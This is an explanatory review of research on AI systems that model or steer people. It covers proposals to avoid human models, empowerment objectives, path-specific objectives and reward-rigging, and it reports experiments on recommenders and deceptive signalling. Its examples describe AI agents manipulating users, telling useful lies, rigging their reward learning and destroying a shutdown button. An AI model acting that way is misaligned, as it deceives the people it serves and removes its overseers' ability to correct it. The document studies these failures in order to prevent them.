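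None of these studies varied the accuracy of the human model and then measured how far an assistant could steer real people. Researchers could do this by adapting Suh and colleagues' design. They would train one assistant against a role-playing simulator and another against a learned one, reward both for changing the simulated user's beliefs, and compare their effects on volunteers. Using invented investment funds, as in the DeepMind experiments, would keep the risk to participants low.

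## Building assistants without models of people or their goals

Nobody yet knows how much a better human model would help an assistant steer real people. Some researchers think the danger is plausible enough that developers should try to build AI without human models. A milder proposal is to let the AI predict what people will do but not infer what they want.

### The case against human models

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, imagine an AGI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers first try it on made-up cities, and the designs look good to them. These designs probably are good if the AGI knows little about people, but an AGI that can predict what people approve of may have found designs that only look good.

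Suppose half of the possible designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of those. If they also approve 20% of the bad ones, an approved design has an 82% chance of being good. But if the AGI can make bad designs so convincing that reviewers approve 90% of them too, that chance falls to 50%, the same as without any review.

Leaving out the human model doesn't remove this problem entirely. Developers who keep rebuilding a system until they like its designs may end up selecting one that misleads them, even if it has no model of them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this selection pressure weaker, because it acts only when the developers change the system, whereas an AGI with a human model can optimize for approval all the time.

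Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a bug could make an AGI pursue some goal without limit. They would rather that goal were something abstract, like solving puzzles, than something close to human values with the sign reversed. A system that knows how people react can also more easily hide its activity or exploit their mistakes. They write, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." More speculatively, a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that predicts goal-directed people might develop goal-directed parts of its own, though they think modelling people makes this only slightly more likely.

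Garrabrant later explained that modeling people is "close" to manipulating them in the sense that developers who inspect a system may be unable to tell which it is doing, even if the system is unlikely to start manipulating anyone. Checking that a system is reasoning about physics and not about people should be easier than checking that its reasoning about people is harmless.

### An AI that may not model minds

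Yudkowsky had already proposed a restriction of this kind. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, describes an AI that carries out limited tasks on request and may model minds only in ways its designers have approved. It could understand materials and machines without restriction. The name refers to the behaviourist psychologists, who worked when, according to Arbital, talking about people's inner mental lives was considered unprestigious.

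The entry outlines two designs for such an AI. One would detect when its reasoning was about to involve a mind and switch to an approved, simpler model. The other could not improve itself, and its designers would limit its abilities so that it was never much good at modelling people. The first design needs a reliable way to recognize every attempt to model a person, including attempts to model anything that people partly affect. For a transit system, that covers nearly everything, from passenger numbers to vandalism.

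Arbital calls this a very severe restriction, which would also rule out some obvious ways for the AI to learn what its users value. A commenter on the entry thought it would be shocking if anyone gave up that much effectiveness for safety. The commenter also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier, because an AI that becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people probably has a deeper fault that will cause trouble anyway.

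### What developers would give up

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is unclear how to make an AI without human models useful, since people's preferences are the main source of information about which behaviour is useful. Somebody has to turn a vague request into an exact specification, and exact specifications usually leave out things people care about. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. For some tasks, copying human thinking may also be the best way to perform well. They don't regard their case for avoiding human models as decisive, and mainly want more practical research on building AI without them.

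Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that few people work on this but thought there was a good reason. An AI could behave in a vast number of ways, and each yes-or-no fact about what people want rules out about half of them. The most useful AI will be the one that has learned the most such facts, and an AI that has learned enough of them understands people very well. Shah argued that methods such as limiting an AI's side effects seem to avoid human models only because researchers have shown how these methods might make an AI safe, not how they would make it useful.

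Developers would therefore have to accept a weaker product while their competitors did not. Shah could see this happening if the whole world agreed to it, or if one group got so far ahead that it could use its AI to stop everyone else. But in the second case, the AI would have to help carry out a world-changing plan without considering how people would respond to any step. The group would have to devise the plan itself and use the AI for narrow technical help, such as inventing a new technology.

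When Shah and Garrabrant discussed this in 2021, they also identified a drawback of human oversight. If developers judge an AI's reasoning as well as its results, their feedback teaches it a lot about the people judging it. Shah had not appreciated this before and accepted it as a point in Garrabrant's favour, at least for an AI that does physics. (An AI that does marketing already needs to know so much about people that the extra feedback hardly matters.) But an AI that gets no feedback on its reasoning may learn to reason in ways that nobody understands. Shah also feared that a far more capable AI of this kind might seek resources and quickly learn about people in order to get them.

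Garrabrant replied that the two approaches carry different kinds of risk, so researchers should study both. Garrabrant thought there was only a small chance that AI without human models could do enough to secure a good future, but considered that sufficient reason to investigate. Shah thought the approach that uses human feedback was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

### Language models learn by predicting people

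Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that developers could make an AI less likely to model humans by training it in computer-generated worlds instead of on human text and video. The makers of today's leading assistants did the opposite. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict how documents continue, and people wrote most of those documents.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story that one of Anthropic's models completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. In the model's continuation, David gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model has to represent what Linda believes, what David wants and what the story's author is likely to do with the two characters. Marks and colleagues argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate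 many such characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant.

If they are right, a developer cannot get a behaviourist AI by removing a component from a language model, because the model works partly by using information about people. Removing social topics from the training data would help only partly, since even a mathematics textbook reflects its author's choices about what to explain. The strict proposal still makes sense for specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Shah himself gave AlphaFold as an example of scientific AI that needs no human model.

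Human models may also make it easier to check an assistant for some problems. Marks and colleagues cite research on the patterns inside a model that represent sycophancy or secrecy in human characters. When researchers strengthen these patterns, the assistant shows the same behaviours. If a deceptive assistant resembles a deceptive character, developers can learn from many existing examples and watch for the same patterns, which partly answers Garrabrant's worry about inspection. However, Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains, and they warn that current methods may mostly find the patterns that are easiest to interpret.

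### Helping without guessing the goal

The milder proposal needs an objective for the AI other than a guess about what the person wants. One candidate is the person's empowerment, meaning how much their actions influence future states of the world. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) describes it as the logarithm of the number of distinguishable future states the person can reach. Suppose someone stands in a corridor with four rooms. If only one door opens, their empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If all four open, it is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment will therefore unlock the doors without knowing which room the person wants.

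Being able to end up in many places is not enough. If a moving walkway carried the person to a random room whatever they did, they could still end up in any of the four, but they would have no influence over which. The usual definition therefore measures the mutual information between the person's action a and a future state s⁺, which is how much knowing the action helps to predict the state:

I(a; s⁺) = Σ P(a, s⁺) · log₂ [P(s⁺ | a) / P(s⁺)]

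Classical empowerment is the most influence a person's actions could have on future states, across all the ways they could choose those actions. This maximum is hard to compute in large environments. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) instead uses "effective empowerment", the influence the person's actions have given how they actually behave. Its program learns to predict future states both with and without the person's action as an input, then rewards the assistant when knowing the action improves the prediction.

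Myers and colleagues prove that a person's average reward is at least (e/β)·√E, where E is effective empowerment and β is the person's reliability in the Boltzmann formula. The proof assumes that the assistant looks far enough ahead, that every state is reachable and that people's goals are spread evenly over all states. It therefore doesn't show whether a particular person benefits. They also point out that a couple who have a child will have fewer holiday options, but nobody wants an assistant that discourages them from starting a family.

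They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a program that imitates human players in place of a real person.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | *AvE* | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in all three kitchens, but the assistant that inferred rewards did no better than random in two of them, so this is weak evidence against inferring goals in general. In one kitchen, the new method's assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. Filling the second pot might have been quicker, but following the person's lead gave the person's action more effect.

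### Empowering a programmer

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to programming assistants, which often write long blocks of code based on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants. When programmers type something predictable, their actions carry little information about the finished program, so the assistant should write those parts and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

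To train the assistant, the researchers take an existing program, cut it off at a random point and have a language model estimate the probability of each piece of text that follows. The assistant then learns to write the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80% and the next four pieces have probabilities of 95%, 95%, 90% and 30%. The first three have a combined probability of 81%, and adding the fourth lowers it to 24%, so the assistant learns to write three pieces and stop.

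In a double-blind study, 18 people worked on a programming problem with this assistant and with a baseline that used the same underlying model without the additional training and limited each suggestion to 20 tokens.

| Measure | Trained to empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
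| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |

The differences in enjoyment, acceptance and deletions were statistically significant, but people may have liked the new assistant's suggestions only because they were shorter and less frequent. Tests with a simulated programmer partly address this, because the new assistant led to more correct programs than an untrained model limited to even shorter suggestions. In the main simulated tests, the language model Gemma 3 was used both to simulate the programmer and to write the training programs, so the assistant had learned to predict the output of the model it was tested with. But it also led to more correct programs than the baseline when a different model, Llama 3.3, simulated the programmer.

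### Whose empowerment counts

An assistant can give one person more influence by taking it from somebody else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an assistant in 400 small grid worlds with movable boxes. They trained one assistant to maximize the user's effective empowerment three steps ahead and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted the worlds in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

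| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Neither assistant's objective included the bystander's interests. In some worlds the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal, and in others it left the bystander shut in a corner because freeing them didn't help the user. The goal-inferring assistant often froze the bystander, perhaps because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's goal. The other assistant calculated empowerment as if the bystander moved at random, so its calculation already accounted for those movements. Avoiding goal inference therefore reduced the harm when the assistant was powerful, but didn't prevent it.

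Yang and colleagues also tried maximizing the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 worlds where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure of power that covers everyone and gives priority to those who have least. Their AI has no beliefs about anyone's actual goals. It has a model of how a person would act if they had a given goal g, which gives the chance C(g) that they would achieve it, with a discount for delay. A person's power is then

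power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum covers all possible goals and ζ, usually 2, favours goals the person can achieve reliably. To combine different people's power, they use −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·power), where a larger ξ gives more protection to the least powerful. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each score 1.0, while one with 3 bits and one with 1 bit score only 0.68.

Because the model allows for human error, adding options can reduce a person's power. For example, suppose someone picks the right option from two 88% of the time and makes more mistakes as the list grows. Ignoring delay, their power is 0.63 bits with two options, 1.09 with six and 0.65 with twenty. The AI would therefore offer about six, whereas under classical empowerment it would offer as many as possible.

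### Empowerment and predicted responses

An AI that maximizes empowerment may still choose its actions by predicting how people will respond. The example of the "recommended" badge shows how much depends on the definition of empowerment. The person values A at 2 and B at 1, and chooses A 73% of the time when the display is neutral. Suppose the AI has a weaker badge that adds only 1 to an option's apparent value.

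| What the AI maximizes | Neutral | Badge on A | Badge on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical empowerment (bits) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Effective empowerment (bits) | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Heitzig and Potham's power (bits) | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| The person's own value | 1.73 | 1.88 | 1.50 |

Classical empowerment requires a model of what people can do, but not of what they will do. It gives the AI no reason to use the badge, because the person could choose either option whatever the display shows.

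Effective empowerment favours putting the badge on B, the option the person likes less. This makes the person equally likely to choose A or B, so their choice is less predictable and counts as having more influence. The AI has learned only that the person usually chooses A, not that they prefer it, but this is enough to make it steer them away from what they want.

Heitzig and Potham's AI also predicts how people would respond to the badge, but it considers both people who want A and people who want B, and concludes that a neutral display serves them best. But if people got what they wanted less than two thirds of the time, the same formula with ζ = 2 would favour a slight push towards one of the options, and it wouldn't matter which.

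Ellis and colleagues' programming assistant, by contrast, learns from finished programs. It uses predictions about the programmer to decide where to stop writing, and its training does not reward it for changing what the programmer does next.

Heitzig and Potham expect that their AI might sometimes mislead people about one another, although they have not analysed this formally. Suppose two neighbours would each help dig a well if they expected the other to help, but each doubts that the other will. The AI could increase their power by falsely telling each that the other has already agreed. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the AI when people's beliefs about one another differ from its own predictions. To apply that penalty, the AI would need to model people's beliefs, which takes more knowledge of their minds than the original proposal required.

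## Ignoring effects that pass through the person

Even an AI with a detailed human model has no reason to steer a person if its objective leaves out whatever it would gain by changing them. To calculate such an objective, designers must decide what the AI should assume about the person in place of their real reaction.

### Taking one channel as given

Jessica Taylor gave an early formula for this in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), which develops an idea of Chris Olah's. Let B be the channel that the AI should ignore and C the outcome, with utility U(C). The channel might be whether someone presses an off switch, or what a user believes. Taylor scores a possible way of acting, d′, against the AI's actual way of acting, d. Each is a probability distribution over actions:

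v_d(d′) = Σ d(a) · d′(a′) · P(b | do(a)) · E[U(C) | do(a′), do(b)]

The word "do" marks a variable that the calculation sets directly, rather than one that someone observes. The sum covers every pair of actions, a and a′, and every state b of the channel. The probability that d gives to a is d(a). Action a determines what happens to the channel, and a′ determines everything else. The AI's way of acting is optimal if no d′ scores higher against it, so the AI looks for the best action while taking the state of the channel as given.

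Taylor's example is an AI with a shutdown button and four possible actions.

| Action | Where the button ends up | Payoff if the button is up | Payoff if the button is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Up | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Down | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips, which leads a person to press the button | Down | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | Up | 9 | 0 |

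An ordinary maximizer compares the actual results of the four actions (0, 5, 0 and 9) and destroys the button. Under Taylor's rule, no single action is optimal. If the AI always shuts down, the button stays up, and making 10 paperclips would have scored higher. If it always makes 10 paperclips, the button goes down, and shutting down would have scored higher. The only solution is to shut down half the time and make 10 paperclips the other half. Both actions then score 5, while pressing the button scores 2.5 and destroying it scores 4.5.

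The AI therefore leaves the button alone, as Taylor intended. But its real payoff is always 0, because it makes paperclips only when doing so leads someone to press the button, and shuts down only when nobody has asked it to.

The rule can also make an AI ignore useful evidence. Suppose an AI sees a coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Someone will press a button if the coin landed heads, whatever the AI makes. A paperclip is worth 3 if they press it and a staple is worth 2 if they do not; otherwise both are worth nothing. An AI that made a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails would average 2.5. Taylor's formula samples the button's state independently of the coin, so the AI values a paperclip at 1.5 and a staple at 1 however the coin lands. It therefore always makes paperclips and averages 1.5. The AI could not influence the button, so the rule lowers its average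 by 1 without preventing any steering. Similarly, an assistant that followed this rule could see a user growing confused and not adjust its behavior.

*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* describes a simpler variant, which fixes the button's probabilities beforehand by assuming that the AI acts in some default way. Taylor replied that these probabilities may then be far from the real ones. If the default is to act at random, and nobody would bother to switch off an AI that acts at random, the AI will assign a high probability to the button staying up and will make no effort to check.

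A later comment on the note describes another loophole in the variant. The AI buys a lottery ticket and presses the button itself if the ticket loses, so given that the button is up, the ticket must have won. Suppose the prize is worth 1,000, the odds of winning are one in a million, and the fixed probabilities put the button up half the time. The ticket then scores at least 500, although its expected value is 0.001. Taylor's own formula avoids this because it sets the button's position directly, which does not affect whether the ticket wins.

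Both approaches have trouble with reflective consistency, which requires that an AI following a rule would choose to keep following it. In a ten-step version of the paperclip game, Taylor looked for a rule that would stop the AI making paperclips once someone had pressed the button, but found none that was reflectively consistent. One suggested fix was for the AI to update its probabilities for the button as evidence came in. Taylor objected that such an AI might choose to modify itself to keep its first estimate permanently, because it calculates as if the button were unconnected to its decisions.

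### Rewards that an AI can choose for itself

The person's answers about what they want are another channel an AI could exploit. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an AI that learns its reward function while it is already trying to maximize it. They write h for the AI's complete history of actions and observations, and P(R | h) for the probability it then gives to each reward function R. If the AI follows policy π, the reward function it can expect to end up with is

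Σ_h P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R

The learning process is riggable if this average depends on the AI's policy, because the AI can then push its learning towards rewards that are easier to earn. The process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the right reward function and the AI only learns those facts. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one may still be influenceable.

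The main example is a child who asks one parent which career to follow and accepts the answer. Becoming a banker yields a reward of 10 by the banker's standard, and becoming a doctor yields 1 by the doctor's standard.

| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Kind of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, equally likely to be either career | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
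| Either career, each parent independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

If the parents always agree, the child learns a fact by asking either one. If they answer independently, the child cannot make banking more likely on average, but when they disagree, the choice of whom to ask still determines the career. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" is therefore choosing a career while only appearing to ask for advice.

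Suppose that asking the mother lowers the score by 1 point under either standard. A banker would then score 10 after asking the father and 9 after asking the mother, and a doctor would score 1 and 0. Asking the father is better whichever career is right. But the child compares 9 as a banker after asking the mother with 1 as a doctor after asking the father, and so asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that the best policy never makes this sacrifice if the learning process is unriggable, and that any riggable process will lead to it under some relabelling of the rewards.

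Being unriggable is not enough to prevent manipulation, though. Suppose a coin decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the coin lands, the AI can swap the rewards so that it gets the reward if its own side loses. Each reward function remains equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the AI will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

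Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to base the reward on what would have happened under a default policy. Suppose we tell an AI to maximize the reward that someone will write in an envelope in an hour. The AI can forge the message. It would gain nothing by doing so if we instead told it to maximize the reward that the person would have written had we never switched it on.

They tested this in a small grid. An AI can walk to some money (10 points by the banker's standard) or a stethoscope (1 point by the doctor's), and can visit either parent first. It loses 0.1 points each turn. The counterfactual AI takes the right standard to be whatever the mother would say if asked, and the table shows both AIs' scores by that standard.

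| What the parents would say | Ordinary AI's own estimate | Ordinary AI's true reward | Counterfactual AI's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary AI knows what the mother will say but has to go and hear it before the answer counts. In the second, it avoids both parents because it can treat the money as half right until it asks. When the parents' answers are independent, it asks the father because he is nearer.

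In an assistance game, θ is a fact about the person that the AI cannot change, so learning θ is uninfluenceable. Taking a person's latest preferences as the goal is riggable if the AI can change them, as it could with Bob and the conspiracy theories. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore decide a great deal in advance, including exactly what counts as asking a parent. This makes the AI harder to correct if they decide wrongly.

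### The person as they would have been

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalizes these ideas to an AI that acts over many steps in a world where only some parts are off limits. It calls a part of the world delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable. A part is subtle if it is hard to specify a reward for, perhaps because nobody has the right to rank the possibilities, as with people's political beliefs. It is manipulable if deliberate action can easily make it worse. The paper divides the state of the world into a delicate part z and a robust part s, and designers can safely reward the AI for changing s.

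Researchers use causal influence diagrams to find out what an AI has reason to change. In these graphs, arrows run from causes to effects, and special nodes mark the AI's decision and its utility. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects test results, so the lecturer may have reason to control attendance. Illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer cannot change who is ill. The paper proves that a diagram allows a control incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to the utility. *MONA* (2025) uses the same test to show that an AI optimizing only for the present step has no control incentive over later states.

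A path-specific objective removes the paths that run through the delicate state. Suppose an action a would leave the person in state Z_a, and a default action ā would leave them in state Z_ā. The whole gain from taking a instead of ā splits into two parts:

U(a, Z_a) − U(ā, Z_ā) = [U(a, Z_ā) − U(ā, Z_ā)] + [U(a, Z_a) − U(a, Z_ā)]

The first bracket is the gain from taking action a rather than ā if the person stays as they would have been under ā. The second is the extra gain from changing the person. Farquhar and colleagues keep only the first. Since U(ā, Z_ā) does not depend on a, the AI then maximizes U(a, Z_ā).

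A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) describes an example of the effect. A website suggests five posts, one at a time, and the reader leaves after declining one. Readers click on a cat post 50% of the time and a panda post 40% of the time. But after reading one panda post, they become fascinated and click on every later panda post.

| Suggestions | Expected clicks | Expected clicks by the reader's original tastes |
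|---|---|---|
| Five cat posts | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Five panda posts | 2.00 | 0.66 |

An ordinary recommender shows pandas, which gains 1.03 clicks over the default of showing cats. Showing the less popular topic loses 0.31 clicks, but changing the reader's tastes gains 1.34. A path-specific recommender counts only the loss, so it shows cats.

When the AI acts over several steps, it also has to ignore its indirect influence on the person. For example, a recommender might change someone's opinions by first getting them to visit more often. Farquhar and colleagues therefore cut the arrows into the delicate state from both the AI's actions and the robust state. At each step, the AI plans for the actions it expects to take later and assumes that the person develops as they would under the default.

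A similar method appeared earlier in medical statistics. *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways* (2018) shows, using HIV treatment as an example, how to choose treatments for their effect along some causal paths while calculating as if the patient had received reference treatments along the others. Farquhar and colleagues also show that Taylor's rule, the counterfactual rewards of Armstrong and colleagues, and several other safety proposals fit within their framework. These proposals differ mainly in the default they use.

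### Ice cream and a person in the way

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate their method with an AI that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is blocking it. The AI can barge the person into the river, which gives no reward in itself but opens the short way.

The person's position is the delicate state, and the AI calculates as if the person stays where they are now. While the person is on the path, the AI therefore assigns no value to taking the short way, even in a plan that starts with barging.

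| AI | What it does | Reward | Reward with a penalty of 11 for barging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |

In a case this simple, the designers could have added the penalty themselves. But the path-specific AI behaves well without it, which matters when nobody knows how to specify the penalty.

Unlike the AI that ignored the coin, this one responds to what has already happened. If it acts at random 10% of the time, as in the example, and accidentally knocks the person into the river, it then takes the short way, because its calculation now starts with the person in the river. Its average reward with the penalty is 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this flexibility is often what people want. But the AI still has no reason to help the person out, because it treats the person's position neither as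 a means nor as an end.

### Tastes that drift without a push

A path-specific objective makes an AI safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is both delicate and stable to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but stays shut when someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions.

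The main experiment tests the method in a setting that is not stable, a simulated website built by David Krueger and colleagues with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks recommend articles and learn from clicks. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often, and all users grow more interested in whatever they see. The program regularly replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best, and this favours recommenders whose users have become more predictable.

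Farquhar and colleagues changed the score that the program uses to pick the best recommenders. They treated users' tastes as delicate and their loyalty as robust, on the view that a site may fairly win loyalty by serving people well. They compared three defaults:

| Default | What the score assumes about users' tastes | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | They develop as they would under random recommendations | The designer can simulate the whole system |
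| State baseline | Each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular with them at every step | The designer knows how tastes usually change |
| Fixed state | They stay as they were at the start | The designer can record them and expects little change |

Over 100 runs, all three reduced the drift in users' tastes compared with ordinary training. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. None meaningfully reduced recommendation accuracy or changed how loyalty developed, and they lengthened training by less than 15%. An alternative that moves recommenders to different users at every step looked better at first, but it eventually made the recommenders more accurate and led to more drift.

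Tastes still drifted under every method, including random recommendations, because users grow fonder of anything they see. A good recommender shows people the same topics more often, so their tastes change faster even if the recommender has no incentive to change them. The experiment shows that such an incentive can add to the drift, and that removing the incentive doesn't stop the rest of the drift. On a real website, the size of each part would depend on how much people's tastes respond to what they see. In the experiment, the researchers chose how strong that response was.

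### What a default leaves out

The AI must be unable to affect the default state assumed for the person, even indirectly, or it will again have an incentive to influence the person. Designers can otherwise choose any default, and their choice can matter more than it did in the recommender simulation.

Suppose a driver is heading for a broken bridge, and an AI can say nothing, call out a warning or lower a barrier. The driver would heed a warning. The penalty is 10 for an accident, 0.1 for the warning and 1 for the barrier. The designers treat the driver's intentions as delicate because they do not want the AI to manipulate people.

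| What the AI does | Real outcome | Score if the default is silence | Score if the default is a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Warns the driver | −0.1 | −10.1 | −0.1 |
| Lowers the barrier | −1 | −1 | −1 |

With silence as the default, the AI assumes that the driver will keep going whatever it says, so it lowers the barrier instead of giving a warning. The objective was meant to protect the driver's mind from influence, but it leads the AI to use force when a warning would have been enough. The result is worse with a warning as the default. The AI then assumes that the driver already knows about the bridge, so it sees no reason to lose 0.1 by giving the warning, and it lets the driver crash.

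The default is therefore an assumption about the person, not a safe action that the AI will fall back on, and the AI has no reason to make that assumption true. Taylor's rule partly avoids this problem by requiring the assumed state of the channel to match the AI's actual behaviour. But the AI would still lower the barrier under this rule, because a warning has a drawback and the AI may not count its benefit.

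The simplest solution is to treat the driver's values as delicate and their beliefs about the road as robust. The AI would then warn the driver, but it would also gain from telling useful lies, such as that the police are waiting on the bridge. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical choice, and that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables.

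### Effects that experiments cannot separate

Even with an agreed default, designers may be unable to measure the responses that a path-specific objective depends on. A website can show different users different articles and compare what they do. But the objective requires knowing how someone would respond to the new article if their tastes had developed as though they had seen the old one, and nobody is ever in that position.

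Experiments can sometimes determine effects over a single step, but generally not over several, because the robust state lies on both kinds of path. For example, the time someone spends on a site affects both how often they click and what they come to like. The objective uses the new value of that time for clicks and the old value for tastes, but no experiment can give the same person both values at once.

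A designer can do this calculation in a simulation, as Farquhar and colleagues did. With real people, it needs further assumptions about how different hypothetical versions of a person relate to one another. They point out that even an inaccurate estimate removes the control incentive, as long as the AI's action does not affect the estimate. However, an AI with a poor estimate may serve the person badly, just as someone would if they relied on an outdated description of the person's tastes.

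### The sword and the mace

Armstrong and Gorman argue that missing data can make manipulation possible again. They give the example of mobile games, where some algorithms match a new player with a stronger opponent who has an expensive weapon. The new player loses, attributes the loss to the weapon and buys it. A game company that wanted to stop this could have the AI predict what the player would buy if the match had not changed the player's ranking of the weapons.

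This works if the choice is between a plain longsword and a flashy, expensive sword that is no better. Either match teaches the player that swords are useful, so the matches differ only in how they lead the player to rank the two swords. If the AI holds the player's original ranking fixed, it predicts that they will buy the cheaper sword after either match, so it has no reason to pick the opponent with the flashy one.

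If the expensive weapon is a mace, the player also starts to learn how to use one during the match. Suppose the longsword costs 5 and the mace costs 20.

| Opponent's weapon | Skill the player learns | How the player ranks the weapons | What the player buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Equal | Longsword (5) |
| Mace | Mace | Mace better | Mace (20) |
| Mace, with the original ranking | Mace | Equal | Never observed |

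The AI needs the last row. It could assume that purchases follow the ranking and fill in 5, or that they follow skill and fill in 20. Its data fit both assumptions equally well. If it fills in 20, it matches players with maces exactly as before, so the restriction has no effect.

Data on rare cases may not help much. For example, one artist might rank the weapons equally after the match but buy the mace for its looks, and the AI could then base its treatment of every player on that artist. A person's opinions share information with nearly everything they do, and Armstrong and Gorman conclude that the method becomes unreliable whenever the protected variable shares information with something the AI may still use.

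The researchers who proposed the method replied that they largely agreed. They said the absence of a control incentive means only that changing the person is not one of the AI's subgoals, and the AI may still change them as a side effect. They adopted the name "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong and Gorman answered that the danger goes beyond side effects, because an AI can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

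Farquhar and colleagues accept the general problem and give a simpler case of it, in which the content that most interests someone, given their present views, also radicalizes them. A recommender that optimizes for their present views will show them this content even if it has no incentive to change those views and its model has no errors. Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example works the same way when the AI judges content by the tastes of a trusting reader.

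### Teaching and telling the truth

The broken bridge example suggests that an AI that plans as if people did not react has no reason to tell them anything. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tested this with two small games in which one player sends a signal and another responds to it.

In the war game, the signaller is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and can defend or retreat. The other player sees that choice and decides whether to attack, which benefits it only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 for not being attacked and 1 for doing what suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). Without restrictions, a weak signaller learns to defend, which deceives the other player into leaving it alone. Sahbane and colleagues trained a signaller that could not influence the other player's decision during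 training. It learned to defend when strong and retreat when weak, which honestly reveals its type. By these payoffs, honesty lowers the signaller's average from 2.9 to 2.8.

In the other game, the signaller sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and the other player guesses it. The signaller gains when the guess is right, except that one time in ten it can gain more by getting the other player to guess the next number up. The signaller can gain only by influencing the guess, so when its training ignores that influence, every signal is equally good. It therefore learned nothing, which left the other player with no better than a one in three chance of being right. Even a signaller that lied one time in ten would have let them guess correctly 90% of the time.

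Honesty in the war game was therefore a by-product. The signaller had a separate reason to do what suited its type, and this happened to make its behaviour informative. Teachers and advisers usually have no such reason, because they speak only to affect the listener.

Sahbane and colleagues propose an alternative called shielding, which lets the signaller influence people but rejects deceptive policies. The program starts with a policy known to be safe and adopts a better one only after checking that the signaller never intentionally causes the other player's decision through a false belief that the signaller does not share. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both games. However, the check covered every possible situation, which is feasible only in tiny games. It also required inferring the other player's beliefs, so shielding needs an adequate human model and a definition of deception.

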